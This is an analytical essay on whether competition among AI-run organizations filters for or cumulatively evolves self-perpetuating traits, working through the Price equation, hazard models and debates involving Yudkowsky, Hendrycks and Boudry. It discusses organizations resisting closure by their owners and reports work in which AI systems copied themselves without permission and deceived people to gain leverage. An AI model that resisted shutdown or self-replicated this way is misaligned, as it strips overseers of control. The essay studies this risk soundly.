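# Differential survival and cumulative selection among AI-run organizations

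## What filtering and cumulative selection are

An AI-run organization is a firm or other body in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) make most of the operating decisions. Some writers expect competition among such organizations to favor the ones that keep themselves going whether or not people still want them. This argument borrows from evolutionary biology and has two versions. In one, organizations that fail disappear, and those that remain are harder to get rid of. In the other, organizations that succeed pass their traits on to new ones, so that one improvement builds on another. Both processes are called "selection", so a writer who has shown only that failures disappear can easily go on to claim that improvements will accumulate, which would require inheritance.

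A self-perpetuating organization is one whose traits keep it operating even when its owners, customers or overseers would prefer it to end. These traits can be ordinary, such as a large cash reserve, long contracts that are expensive to break, copies of the operating software with several hosting companies, or a charter that gives nobody the power to dissolve the organization. The AI agents don't need to want the organization to survive. For example, a firm with enough cash to cover ten years of costs can outlast a boycott even if none of its agents has ever considered its survival.

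Project Vend, an early trial, illustrates what "AI-run" can mean. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business settings, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, and Anthropic could have ended the trial at any time, so the shop was largely AI-run but not self-perpetuating. The argument about competition concerns populations of more independent organizations, so most of the relevant evidence comes from evolutionary theory and ordinary companies.

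### Four firms and a stoppage

Suppose that four AI-run firms each have a fixed policy of keeping enough cash to cover 1, 2, 3 and 4 months of costs respectively, an average of 2.5 months. Then a payment system breaks down and no firm receives any income for two and a half months. The firms with 1 and 2 months of reserves run out of money and close. The firms with 3 and 4 months survive and rebuild their reserves to the usual level, so the average is now 3.5 months. The average rose because the two least cautious firms failed, not because any firm became more cautious.

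This is filtering, a change in a population's mix because some members fail and others last, without any member passing its traits on. It is also called sorting by differential survival or subset selection. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, use bankruptcy as their standard business example and a herd of reindeer as their natural one. If a wolverine kills the slowest animals, the herd's average speed goes up, although no reindeer runs any faster. In their account, filtering need not improve the population, so a dictator who shut down the most efficient firms would be filtering too. But the trait must not change during the process. If all four firms could have raised their reserves on the eve of the stoppage, nobody could have predicted from their old policies which of them would fail.

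### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price devised a way to account for changes like this one. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written in about 1971 and published twenty years after his death, starts with a row of flasks. Each flask holds a solution of a different strength and has a beaker beside it. Someone pours a lot of the strong solutions and a little of the weak ones into the beakers. The average strength across the beakers, weighted by amount, is then higher than it was across the flasks, though no solution has become stronger. A firm that fails corresponds to a beaker that stays empty. Price counted these "empty packages" so that every member of the original group has exactly one counterpart afterward.

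The equation itself, in the form that Hodgson and Knudsen give (with the letters changed), is:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a member's trait, months of reserve. A member's fitness, w, is the amount of it that exists afterwards for each unit that existed before, so w is 1 for a firm that survives and 0 for a firm that fails. W is the average fitness, ΔZ is the change in the population's average trait, and Δz is the change in one member's own trait. E is the average over all the original members. Cov, the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness.

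Multiplying each firm's fitness by its reserve gives 0, 0, 3 and 4, which average 1.75. Average fitness is 0.5 and the average reserve is 2.5 months, so their product is 1.25. The covariance is therefore 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5. Neither survivor changed its policy, so the last term is zero. Dividing the covariance by the average fitness of 0.5 gives a change of one month, which is the rise in the average reserve from 2.5 to 3.5.

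Now suppose both survivors respond to the stoppage by holding an extra half month. The covariance is still 0.5. The last term becomes (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25, which is half a month after dividing by 0.5 as before, and the average ends at 4. One month of the rise came from the failures and half a month from the survivors' changes. Hodgson and Knudsen call the covariance the selection effect and the last term the transmission effect or, for social populations, an effect of exploration and innovation by individual members. In a population with offspring, the last term also includes any difference between parents and their young.

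*Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) retells an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober that separates the same ingredients. Every child in a certain class is unusually good at music. This could be because the children have had intensive lessons since they were small, or because the school admits only children who pass a hard music exam. Lessons would explain why a given child plays well rather than badly, whereas the exam would explain only why the class contains these children rather than others, since it doesn't teach anyone to play.

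The equation is an identity, true of any population, so a positive covariance cannot show why the poor firms failed. If the breakdown had closed two of the four firms at random, it would still have had a one in six chance of closing the two poorest, and every number above would then have been the same. Price's definition of selection excludes luck because it requires survival to have a non-random relation to the trait. In his example, a shopper who bought "selected eggs" would object on learning that the grocer had picked them at random. Hodgson and Knudsen go further and treat selection as always a causal claim. A wolverine and an avalanche can both thin out a herd, but only the wolverine can be expected to take the slow animals first.

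### Inheritance, and what it adds

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that biologists generally accept as a summary of evolution by natural selection. As Arthur (2026) quotes them in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the individuals in a population differ, the differences give them different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents' contributions to future generations are correlated with those of their offspring. The four firms differ in a way that affects their survival, but they have no offspring, so they don't meet the third condition.

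For organizations, inheritance means that new ones resemble the particular organizations that served as their models or founders more than they resemble the rest. If every new firm holds three months of cash because a bank's lending rules require it, the new firms may look a lot like the surviving ones, but they did not inherit the trait from them. The resemblance need not be exact. Biologists measure it by heritability, roughly the slope of the line relating the offspring's trait to the parents' trait, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that any positive slope can be enough for evolution by natural selection.

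Price noticed that scientists use "selection" for two different things. The older meaning is picking a subset out of a set, as a shopper picks apples from a crate. Darwin's meaning must be different, because offspring are new entities, not a subset of their parents. Hodgson and Knudsen later defined both. In one cycle of subset selection, a population interacts with its environment, which eliminates some kinds of members more than others. In one cycle of generative selection, the interaction leads some kinds to replicate more than others, and replication produces new variants. Dollimore (2013) notes in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique* that by 2010 they were calling generative selection "successor selection".

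They define replication fairly strictly. The source must help cause the copy. The copy must be like the source, including in its ability to produce further copies. The information that makes them alike must come from the source. One of their business examples is a headquarters that uses a single template to open many outlets. An AI-run firm that starts with another firm's prompts, tools and operating rules would also meet these conditions, as long as others could copy it in turn.

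If nothing refills the population, each round of subset selection leaves fewer members and less variety, until one member or none remains. Arthur calls this kind of process a progressive sieve, a phrase from the philosopher Karen Neander. Sand that has gone through three sieves is no finer than sand that has gone through only the finest of the three. Likewise, if the firms go through a stoppage of one and a half months, recover, and then go through one of two and a half months, the same two survive as if only the longer stoppage had happened. If the sieves test different traits, such as cash and then legal standing, the survivors are the firms that would have passed a single test of both.

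The sieve is a simplification, because real failure is partly a matter of chance. Each kind of organization has a hazard, the yearly rate at which organizations of that kind fail or are closed. A kind with a low hazard tends to gain share year after year, so repeated filtering changes the mix of organizations, but it doesn't create new kinds.

Industries seldom run out of firms, because people keep founding new ones, so much depends on where the new firms get their traits. Suppose two newcomers replace the two failures, and their founders pay no attention to the survivors. The newcomers then reflect the entry mix, meaning the shares of different traits among newly founded organizations. If they average 2.5 months, as the original four did, the population average drops from 3.5 to 3. Selection added one month and entry took half a month away. This is replenished filtering, in which new organizations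 keep arriving but do not take their traits from the survivors. The Price equation needs an extra term for entry, since the newcomers have no counterpart among the original four.

If each newcomer instead copies a different survivor, the average stays at 3.5. A copying error can produce a firm with a reserve of 4.5 months, which is more than any of the original firms held. If another, longer stoppage then removes the firms with the smallest reserves and the next newcomers copy the survivors, reserves of 5 or 6 months become possible. Under replenished filtering, a 4.5-month firm appears only if the entry mix already contains one. Cumulative selection is repeated selection in which new variants build on variants that the population retained earlier. Arthur gives general conditions for it that do not require reproduction.

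### A wider use of "sorting"

The word "sorting" has a broader sense in the literature. Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, use it for any differential birth and death among the varying members of a population, whatever the cause. They treat sorting as a description of what happened and selection as one possible cause. Because births count as well as deaths, an industry in which founders copy popular designs would show sorting in their sense without being a case of filtering.

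They wanted the distinction because biological populations are nested, with genes in organisms and organisms in species, and what happens at one level can show up at another. Hermida and Okasha illustrate this with squirrels. Suppose grey squirrels forage better than red ones and eventually drive them to extinction. One species survives and the other does not, but only because individual red squirrels lost to individual grey ones. Hermida and Okasha would ask whether selection among the members explains the link between the group's trait and the group's survival. If it does, there is sorting at the group level but no selection.

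The same question applies to AI-run firms. If one vendor's agent keeps winning tasks from another's, firms built wholly on the losing agent will vanish. The list of surviving firms will then look like the result of competition between types of firm, even though the competition was between agents. Regulating how firms organize themselves might therefore not change the result.

### Does survival alone count as natural selection?

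The biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued in 2014 that natural selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction. He was thinking of the Gaia hypothesis, which says that life regulates conditions on Earth for its own benefit. Selection that depends on reproduction can't explain this, because there is only one Earth. In Hermida and Okasha's account, his argument starts with a population of potentially immortal things that never reproduce or compete with one another. Some happen to acquire changes that make them more likely to last. Over time these make up more of the population, partly because of the changes and not through luck alone. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had been less enthusiastic in 2009, calling selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process".

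Hermida and Okasha agree with Doolittle about the label, on two conditions. The first is that there must be a population. If there is only one long-lived survivor, such as a lone AI-run organization, nobody can tell whether it lasted because of its traits or by chance, just as one toss that lands heads can't show whether the coin's bias was responsible. The second is that survival can be used to explain why a trait spreads or stays common in a population, but not how the trait originated.

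Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, sets a stricter limit: without replication and mutation, selection may only sort the variation present at the start, and that variation can only shrink. Boyle's qualifier, "potentially", is needed because the description fits the four firms, whose policies never change, but not Doolittle's immortals, who keep acquiring new changes. It also would not fit organizations that redesign themselves during their lives.

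### Are populations of organizations Darwinian?

Scholars have had a similar argument about firms. Organizational ecology, a research program that Michael Hannan, John Freeman and others developed in the 1970s and 1980s, treats organizations as too inert to change their core structures much after founding. On this view, an industry changes mainly because some kinds of organization enter and others exit. That is close to replenished filtering, although Hannan and Freeman presented it as Darwinian.

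The philosophers of science Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued in 2009 that organizational ecology was not a Darwinian research program. Dollimore reports two reasons they gave. The first is that organizational ecologists define a population by the form its members share, so any truly new form falls outside the population, and the population can never evolve. The second is that the theory contains no mechanism that would make later organizations resemble successful earlier ones. Reydon and Scholz also concluded that organizational populations in general "do not have what it takes to participate in evolutionary processes".

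Dollimore accepts nearly all of their argument but not its conclusion. Hannan and Freeman admitted that they did not try to explain inheritance, but she thinks this makes their theory incomplete rather than un-Darwinian. She fills the gap with the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact, as a gene does. An interactor meets its environment as a whole, as an organism does, and its success or failure determines which replicators spread. In business, the routines would be the replicators and the firms the interactors, so when successful firms multiply, their routines spread with them.

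This answers the sweeping claim, since nothing about organizations as such rules out inheritance. But it doesn't show whether firms in a given industry actually take their routines from successful predecessors. Hodgson and Knudsen, whose concepts Dollimore relies on, wrote in 2006 that little was known about replicators and interactors at the social level. Answering the question for AI-run firms would also require examining where new firms get their designs, since definitions alone can't settle it.

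### The name and the result

Much of this disagreement is about what to call natural selection. Doolittle and Godfrey-Smith could agree on every fact about the four firms and still disagree about whether the term applies. Reydon, Scholz and Dollimore disagree about more than the term, but they agree that organizational ecology as it stands has no inheritance mechanism. For someone worried about self-perpetuating organizations, it is more useful to ask what a process can produce than what to call it.

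Some self-perpetuating traits are simple. Plenty of founders would choose a large reserve anyway, so the trait is there from the start and filtering can make it common. Hodgson and Knudsen note that elimination could change a population of firms within days. Other traits are complex, needing so many parts to be right together that a random draw would almost never produce them. Suppose an organization can withstand a determined attempt to close it only if ten separate arrangements, from funding and hosting to legal ownership, all fit, and that a founder choosing at random has a one in ten chance of getting each one right. Then one founding in ten billion would have the full set. Filtering would preserve such an organization but would not make one more likely to appear. Cumulative selection could produce one in far fewer foundings, provided that having three or four of the arrangements already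 helps an organization last and that new organizations inherit them.

Founders do not choose at random. A capable designer, human or AI, could deliberately get all ten right at once and so introduce a complex trait among new organizations. Filtering could then make the trait common without inheritance. The designer's intentions would explain why the trait exists, and filtering would explain only how widespread it became.

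## Finding out which process an argument needs

Arguments about competition among AI-run organizations tend to reach one of three conclusions:

- A: The survivors will more often be self-perpetuating than the organizations that started.
- B: Self-perpetuating organizations will come to make up most of a large, continuing population.
- C: Complex means of self-protection will arise that nobody designed.

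It helps to identify which of these claims a writer is making before looking at the evidence, because each needs a different process and A is much easier to support than B or C.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 AI-run organizations, 100 are self-perpetuating. Over ten years, 10 of those 100 close, and so do 540 of the 900 ordinary ones. That leaves 90 self-perpetuating organizations among 450 survivors, so their share has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Filtering was enough to make Conclusion A true.

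Conclusion B is still false, since four survivors in five are ordinary. The later share of self-perpetuating organizations depends on the 550 that founders set up to replace the ones that closed. If one newcomer in ten is self-perpetuating, as at the start, the share in the whole population drops back to 14.5 percent. With this kind of replacement, filtering can raise the share above half only under special conditions on hazards and the entry mix, and with these numbers it never would. If instead each newcomer copies a survivor picked at random, inheritance allows the same difference in survival to produce a majority. The share stays at 20 percent after the refilling, then reaches 36 percent after the second decade and 56 percent after the third.

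Even if self-perpetuating organizations become a majority, that is no evidence for C, because after thirty years of exact copying they have the same kinds of cash reserves, contracts and charters as the original hundred. A more elaborate defense would have to come from cumulative selection or from a designer. If a designer added it, C would strictly be false, because somebody would have designed the protection, but the organization would be just as hard to close.

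Writers rarely say which conclusion they mean, but their wording often shows it. Those who say "only the fittest survive" are claiming no more than A. Those who write about domination, or about what the population will look like in equilibrium, are claiming B. Those who predict that AI systems will evolve ways around human controls are usually claiming C.

### Corporations and stars

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that companies do not evolve as organisms do. He was answering Perry Metzger, who held that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how strong that pressure is. Companies compete, sometimes spin off new companies, and sometimes die. But much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, and a chief executive cannot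 split in two to run both parent and offspring. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, little remains of what selection achieved more than four generations ago. DNA copying, by comparison, makes about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A useful gene therefore lasts long enough to spread through a population, and another gene that depends on it can then arise.

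He ends with seven conditions that together are enough for selection to produce complex adaptations. Things replicate, and they differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction, and offspring inherit those characteristics faithfully over many generations. New births frequently make up a large part of the breeding population, and all of this stays true through many rounds.

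Companies don't copy their traits accurately enough for cumulative selection, and Yudkowsky estimates that they have also had too few generations, at most ten. They do go through filtering, because incompetent companies go bankrupt and the survivors are more likely to have features that help a company stay in business. Yudkowsky compares this with the night sky. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible, so the stars people see are disproportionately long-lived. But a star that happens to burn longer does not pass this on to later stars, so we should not expect stars to contain intricate structures that look designed to keep them burning.

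He also expresses the point in bits of information, where each bit halves the possibilities. Human designers supply a company's complicated features, which might take a thousand bits to specify. Knowing whether the company went bankrupt adds only "a handful of additional bits" to the explanation of what an observer sees. If one company in eight survives, for example, survival accounts for three bits. Picking out the one random founding in ten billion that gets all ten protective arrangements right takes about 33 bits.

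Yudkowsky therefore accepts something like A for ordinary companies and makes a strong case against C, but his case against B is much weaker. Inheritance that fades after four generations is too weak to build a complex trait, but it may still be strong enough to make a simple one common. He also presents his seven conditions as sufficient without proving that each is necessary, and Arthur's conditions do not include the first, replication.

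A reader commenting under the essay accepted that complex structures may need all seven conditions but pointed out that a single step of selection can have dramatic results. The commenter imagined microscopic robots, or nanobots, that copy themselves until a separate circuit shuts off the copying. A mutation leaves one robot's offspring without a working circuit, and they multiply exponentially, even though the mutation only broke one part and nothing complex has evolved.

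The example relies on inheritance, because the fault spreads only through the first faulty robot's descendants, so it is an argument for B without C. The equivalent for AI-run organizations might be a standard founding template under which an organization shuts down unless its owner renews its mandate every year. Suppose one copy loses this rule. If founders, or the organizations themselves, keep copying the faulty version, organizations that nobody has to renew could become the majority. If nobody copies it, only one organization lacks the rule. That might be bad enough if the organization runs something important, but a regulator who worries about single cases doesn't need an evolutionary argument.

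Other readers disputed whether companies really lack inheritance. One thought companies were likely to copy each other's successful ideas without anything resembling reproduction. Another replied that few American companies had adopted W. Edwards Deming's methods of statistical quality control, although he and others had promoted them from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. Neither gave figures, but the exchange shows why asking whether companies can copy each other is too loose. B depends on how often they do it and which traits they copy.

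### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution will shape AI and that the result could be catastrophic. His argument is about AI agents, and companies appear mostly as the organizations that choose, deploy and copy them. He starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention means that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. Any similarity is enough, whether it comes from copying code, reusing training data or imitating another agent's behavior. Hendrycks stresses that retention does not require reproduction.

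His other main premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, by which he means behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and that people could lose control of the future.

One of his illustrations is close to the subject of self-perpetuating organizations. He imagines two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and another so integrated into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are much more likely to deactivate the easy one, which leaves the difficult one "to be propagated into the future". The difference in deactivation is filtering, and it supports A. But "propagated" suggests more than the example shows, because the example leaves the difficult AI running without covering where the next AIs come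 from. If customers keep ordering both kinds in the old proportions, the difficult kind need not become the majority. It would have a better chance if developers modeled new systems on it, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Hendrycks gives some evidence of this kind for software in general. Google's Chrome browser overtook Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its new browser, Edge, on Chrome's underlying technology. The losing product's successor took its design from a particular winner, which is the kind of inheritance B needs. This example is weaker evidence for C, because engineers at both companies designed the changes on purpose.

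Hendrycks makes the larger jump near the end of the paper, where he writes that since evolution by natural selection is assured once basic conditions hold, only the intensity of the pressure remains in question. But a great deal depends on that intensity. Even weak retention, combined with a difference in fitness, may be enough to change how common a trait is, whereas building a complex defense takes retention that lasts. Hendrycks expects the pressure to be high if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is intense. He doesn't list fidelity over many versions, although Yudkowsky's argument depended on it. Hendrycks does say that fast development leaves retention intact, because adjacent versions still resemble each other. But that resemblance can fade quickly over successive versions. If each version keeps half of what distinguished the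 one before, a sixteenth is left after four versions.

None of this rules out C for AI. Software copies far more exactly than a company's culture does, and Hendrycks imagines several AI generations fitting into a few minutes. If those generations also varied and went through repeated selection, it would be reasonable to expect complex defenses that nobody had planned. But that conclusion would rest on these additional facts about AI, which do not follow from Lewontin's three conditions.

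### What breeders want

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. A population can meet them and still have little in common with wild animals competing for food. Using a framework from Godfrey-Smith, they compare cases of evolution along several scales, such as how faithful the copying is and how far success depends on an individual's own features. They give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process.

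Dog breeding meets all three conditions, since dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding, while other breeders have produced fighting dogs because they wanted them. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI will meet a broad definition that includes breeding, then predicts the selfishness that they associate with blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces.

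Hendrycks had partly anticipated this. In an appendix he argues that competition largely dictates what people select, so the line between artificial and natural selection matters little. Boudry and Friederich answer with industries in which competition accompanied greater safety, such as aviation, where airlines advertise their safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. This is also filtering, since it removed an airline with poor security. It shows that competition can reward caution, though regulators and courts were partly responsible, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and is more opaque.

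Most of this dispute is about which traits will spread. Breeding involves inheritance, and its effects accumulate, as the differences between dog breeds show. A critic can therefore accept everything in the reply and still expect selection to transform AI systems. Boudry and Friederich deny that selection will make them selfish by default.

The comparison with dogs only partly works for self-perpetuating organizations, because a breeder can kill a dangerous dog, but owners may be unable to close such an organization. When owners try to close organizations they no longer want, the ones that are hard to close will tend to remain. A can therefore come true even if every owner dislikes the result, as long as the traits that make an organization hard to close don't make it more likely to fail in some other way. B is harder to get, because founders still choose what to start. If they avoid designs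 that are hard to close, few organizations with such designs will enter the population, and few founders will copy the existing ones.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument resumed in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS*, that current trends may soon lead to AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Boudry thought this close to his own distinction between domestication and blind evolution. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In a comment for *PNAS*, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious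 threat but said *Evolvable AI* overstated how close it is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. As AI systems become more complex, evaluators have to judge them by what they do, which limits how well anyone can test for rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behavior without knowing any genetics.

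That reply is fair for dogs, whose temper shows in daily life. It is less reassuring about an organization's resistance to closure, which may show only when somebody tries to close it. A founder who copies the setup of a profitable AI-run firm may have seen only its profits. If the setup includes a charter that nobody can dissolve, the founder copies that too, and a self-perpetuating trait spreads by inheritance although no founder chose it. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention a similar breeding failure, in which potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

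Müller and colleagues also describe how the breeder scenario could lead to the ecosystem one. An AI system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which can help it acquire other abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They cite work in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and other work in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorized copies. They add that this replication is not yet a consequence of evolution, but that it allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

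This argument is more careful than one that goes straight from variation and retention to domination. Self-copying satisfies the first of Yudkowsky's seven conditions, and with software it could well satisfy the one about faithful inheritance. But it doesn't establish that the copies differ in ways that affect how many further copies they leave, or that the process would continue for many rounds before someone stopped it. So the case for C depends on an open ecosystem that keeps going. Boudry largely accepts this conditional claim. He thinks that evolution in the wild could produce systems with an instinct for self-preservation after millions of rounds, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The remaining dispute is over how likely such an ecosystem is, and neither side offers an estimate.

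There is also no agreed way to tell when one scenario has turned into the other. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls the distinction useful but says that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. It proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system of agents around a model. That scope seems right for AI-run organizations, because the features that make an organization hard to close may lie in its contracts or hosting, outside any model.

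Boudry also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, while whole systems do not face survival pressures. That may well be true of models in development, but it is less true of an AI-run company with its own bank account, because the whole company can go out of business.

### Copying a firm

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen to argue that AI-run firms can copy themselves in a way that human firms cannot. Copying is the weakest part of any evolutionary account of ordinary companies. Yudkowsky's chief executive cannot split in two, but an AI agent in the same job is a set of files, and so are its instructions and its records of past decisions. If a second firm starts from a copy of those files, it may resemble the first more closely than any spin-off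 resembles its parent.

If Patel's claim is right, it supplies a premise that arguments for B often leave out. But the premise is about what is possible, and B depends on where new firms actually get their designs. The owner of a successful AI-run firm might expand it instead of starting a second one. Competitors might want to copy it but have no access to the files. Or most founders might buy the same starter package from one vendor, which would be replenished filtering despite the widespread copying.

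Founders copy firms they admire, usually because those firms make money. An organization that keeps going after its customers have left and its owner has tried to close it may last a long time without attracting imitators. The traits that help an organization survive can therefore make it less likely to be copied, so an argument for B also has to show that self-perpetuating organizations both survive long enough and are copied often enough. They might be, if the traits that make a firm hard to close also make it profitable, or if the organizations can copy themselves without waiting for a founder to choose them.

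Better copying doesn't necessarily bring C closer either, because selection needs differences to work on and perfect copies have none. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt the copying instructions of self-replicating devices so that one altered bit would scramble all of them. Each device would then pass on either the original instructions or useless ones, and hardly anything could evolve. An AI-run firm with similarly protected files could spread until its copies filled an industry, but every copy would have only the original's defenses. This spread would be B if the firm is self-perpetuating. Further evolution would need copies that are close to the original but not identical. An owner or agent that deliberately edited the files would be acting as a designer.

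### Coherent corporations

The argument that deals most directly with AI-run organizations comes from legal scholarship. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) asks how the law can hold anyone to account when many interacting AI agents cause harm together. It proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Fines can deter an A-corp only if it behaves as one agent with stable and coherent goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect that most A-corps would come to behave this way without anyone having to inspect the AIs inside.

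They base this on what they call the resource constraint thesis, that an AI without money cannot buy computing power and so cannot do anything. The AI manager that holds an A-corp's digital key therefore has a strong incentive to share control only with AIs whose goals match its own. Sometimes it will misjudge and give broad permissions to an AI with competing goals. Each then has reason to spend the corporation's assets before the other does, and the A-corp soon runs out of money and "dies". The A-corps that remain are those that happened to organize themselves coherently.

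This is filtering, and it makes a good case for a version of A, with coherence in place of self-perpetuation. If incoherent A-corps go bankrupt sooner, the survivors will be more coherent on average than the A-corps that started. Arbel and colleagues also say that "in equilibrium" A-corps will emerge as coherent agents, which is a version of B because it is about the whole population. That population always includes new A-corps that haven't had time to fail. How many A-corps are incoherent at any moment depends on how quickly the incoherent ones fail and how often people found new ones. Arbel and colleagues expect badly matched managers to ruin an A-corp quickly, which is the kind of condition on hazards that can produce B without inheritance. But they don't estimate how quickly, and an A-corp with a large reserve might last for years if its managers' conflict does damage slowly.

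They also suggest that selection will work at "higher levels of abstraction", as AI companies build models that are less likely to ruin an A-corp, users find out which models manage one best, and AIs learn from other AIs' mistakes. All of these would improve the entry mix, which strengthens the case for B. However, most of the improvement would come from people and AIs who study failures and then choose or build something better. An A-corp founded this way need not resemble any particular survivor. The process looks much like Yudkowsky's picture of human companies, in which designers supply most of the information and bankruptcy adds a little.

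Coherence is a different trait from self-perpetuation. An A-corp whose agents all want to complete one warehouse contract and then dissolve the company is perfectly coherent. Arbel and colleagues come closer to addressing self-perpetuation when they argue that AIs that care about their own A-corp will probably make it run more efficiently, so that such A-corps outcompete the rest. They also suggest that the agents inside may come to think of survival as the survival of the corporation. If so, competition over efficiency would leave more companies run by managers with a stake in keeping them open. But in their selection argument, A-corps die by running out of money, so the argument supports A for whatever keeps a corporation solvent. A solvent, efficient and coherent A-corp might still shut down when its owner asks it to.

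## Calculating what filtering alone can do

A calculation can show how common self-perpetuating organizations become without inheritance, and how long that takes. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-run organizations. Ten are self-perpetuating and have a hazard of 0.05 a year. The other 990 are ordinary and have a hazard of 0.20 a year. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

At a hazard of 0.20, about 18 percent of the ordinary organizations close in a year, rather than 20 percent, because the hazard acts continuously on the number remaining. The average life is one divided by the hazard, or 5 years for the ordinary organizations and 20 for the self-perpetuating ones. The hazards stay constant, and no organization changes from one kind to the other.

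What happens next depends on whether and how failed organizations are replaced. In Case 1, they are not. In Case 2, founders keep setting up new organizations but ignore the survivors. In Case 3, a copy of a random survivor replaces each organization that fails.

### Case 1: no newcomers

A constant hazard shrinks a group exponentially. After t years, the expected number of self-perpetuating organizations is 10 × exp(−0.05t), and the expected number of ordinary ones is 990 × exp(−0.20t). Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of the trait, meaning how many organizations have it for each one that doesn't:

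odds = (10/990) × exp(0.15t)

The 0.15 is the gap between the two hazards, and it makes the odds that a surviving organization is self-perpetuating grow by about 16 percent a year. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even when exp(0.15t) equals 99, which gives t = ln(99)/0.15, or about 31 years. By then, on average, only about four of the thousand organizations remain, two of each kind. With so few left, chance matters a lot, and there is about a 9 percent probability that all ten self-perpetuating organizations have failed by then.

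The waiting time is the logarithm of the starting odds against the trait, divided by the gap between the hazards. If 100 of the 1,000 organizations had been self-perpetuating, they would have made up half of the survivors after about 15 years, with 96 organizations left. If only one had been, the wait would be 46 years and the expected number of survivors would be 0.2, so probably none would be left. With the original starting numbers, raising the ordinary hazard to 0.50 cuts the wait to 10 years and leaves 12 organizations. Doubling both hazards halves the wait but still leaves about four, because the number left depends on the ratio of the hazards.

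Conclusion A is therefore true in Case 1, since self-perpetuating organizations make up a larger share of the survivors than of the original group. Case 1 does not support Conclusion B, which is about a large, continuing population. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* describes the same outcome for an imagined set of planets with life, where the persistent ones come to dominate a "reduced population".

The failure rate of the whole population also falls, although no organization becomes safer. The rate is an average of the two hazards, weighted by the share of each kind, so it starts at 0.1985, drops to 0.125 when the two kinds are equally common, and then approaches 0.05. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Two groups with constant risks can produce this decline without anyone reforming,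 because the high-risk people reoffend early and leave the count. In the paper's illustration, at the start, 80 percent of the people have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.01, so the combined rate falls from 0.05 toward 0.01.

*Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) reports a similar effect in simulated ecosystems. With mutation switched off, no new species could appear, yet the average population of the surviving simulations rose over time, simply because simulations with small populations tended to die out.

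The formula for the odds assumes that the gap between the two hazards stays constant. If the hazards change with age, 0.15t becomes the sum of the yearly gaps. For example, if ordinary organizations that survive their first ten years become as durable as the self-perpetuating ones, the odds stop growing after ten years and the self-perpetuating share stays at 4.3 percent.

### Case 2: newcomers that ignore the survivors

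In Case 2, founders set up 200 organizations a year, and 1 percent of these are self-perpetuating, whatever the existing population looks like. So they add two self-perpetuating organizations and 198 ordinary ones each year.

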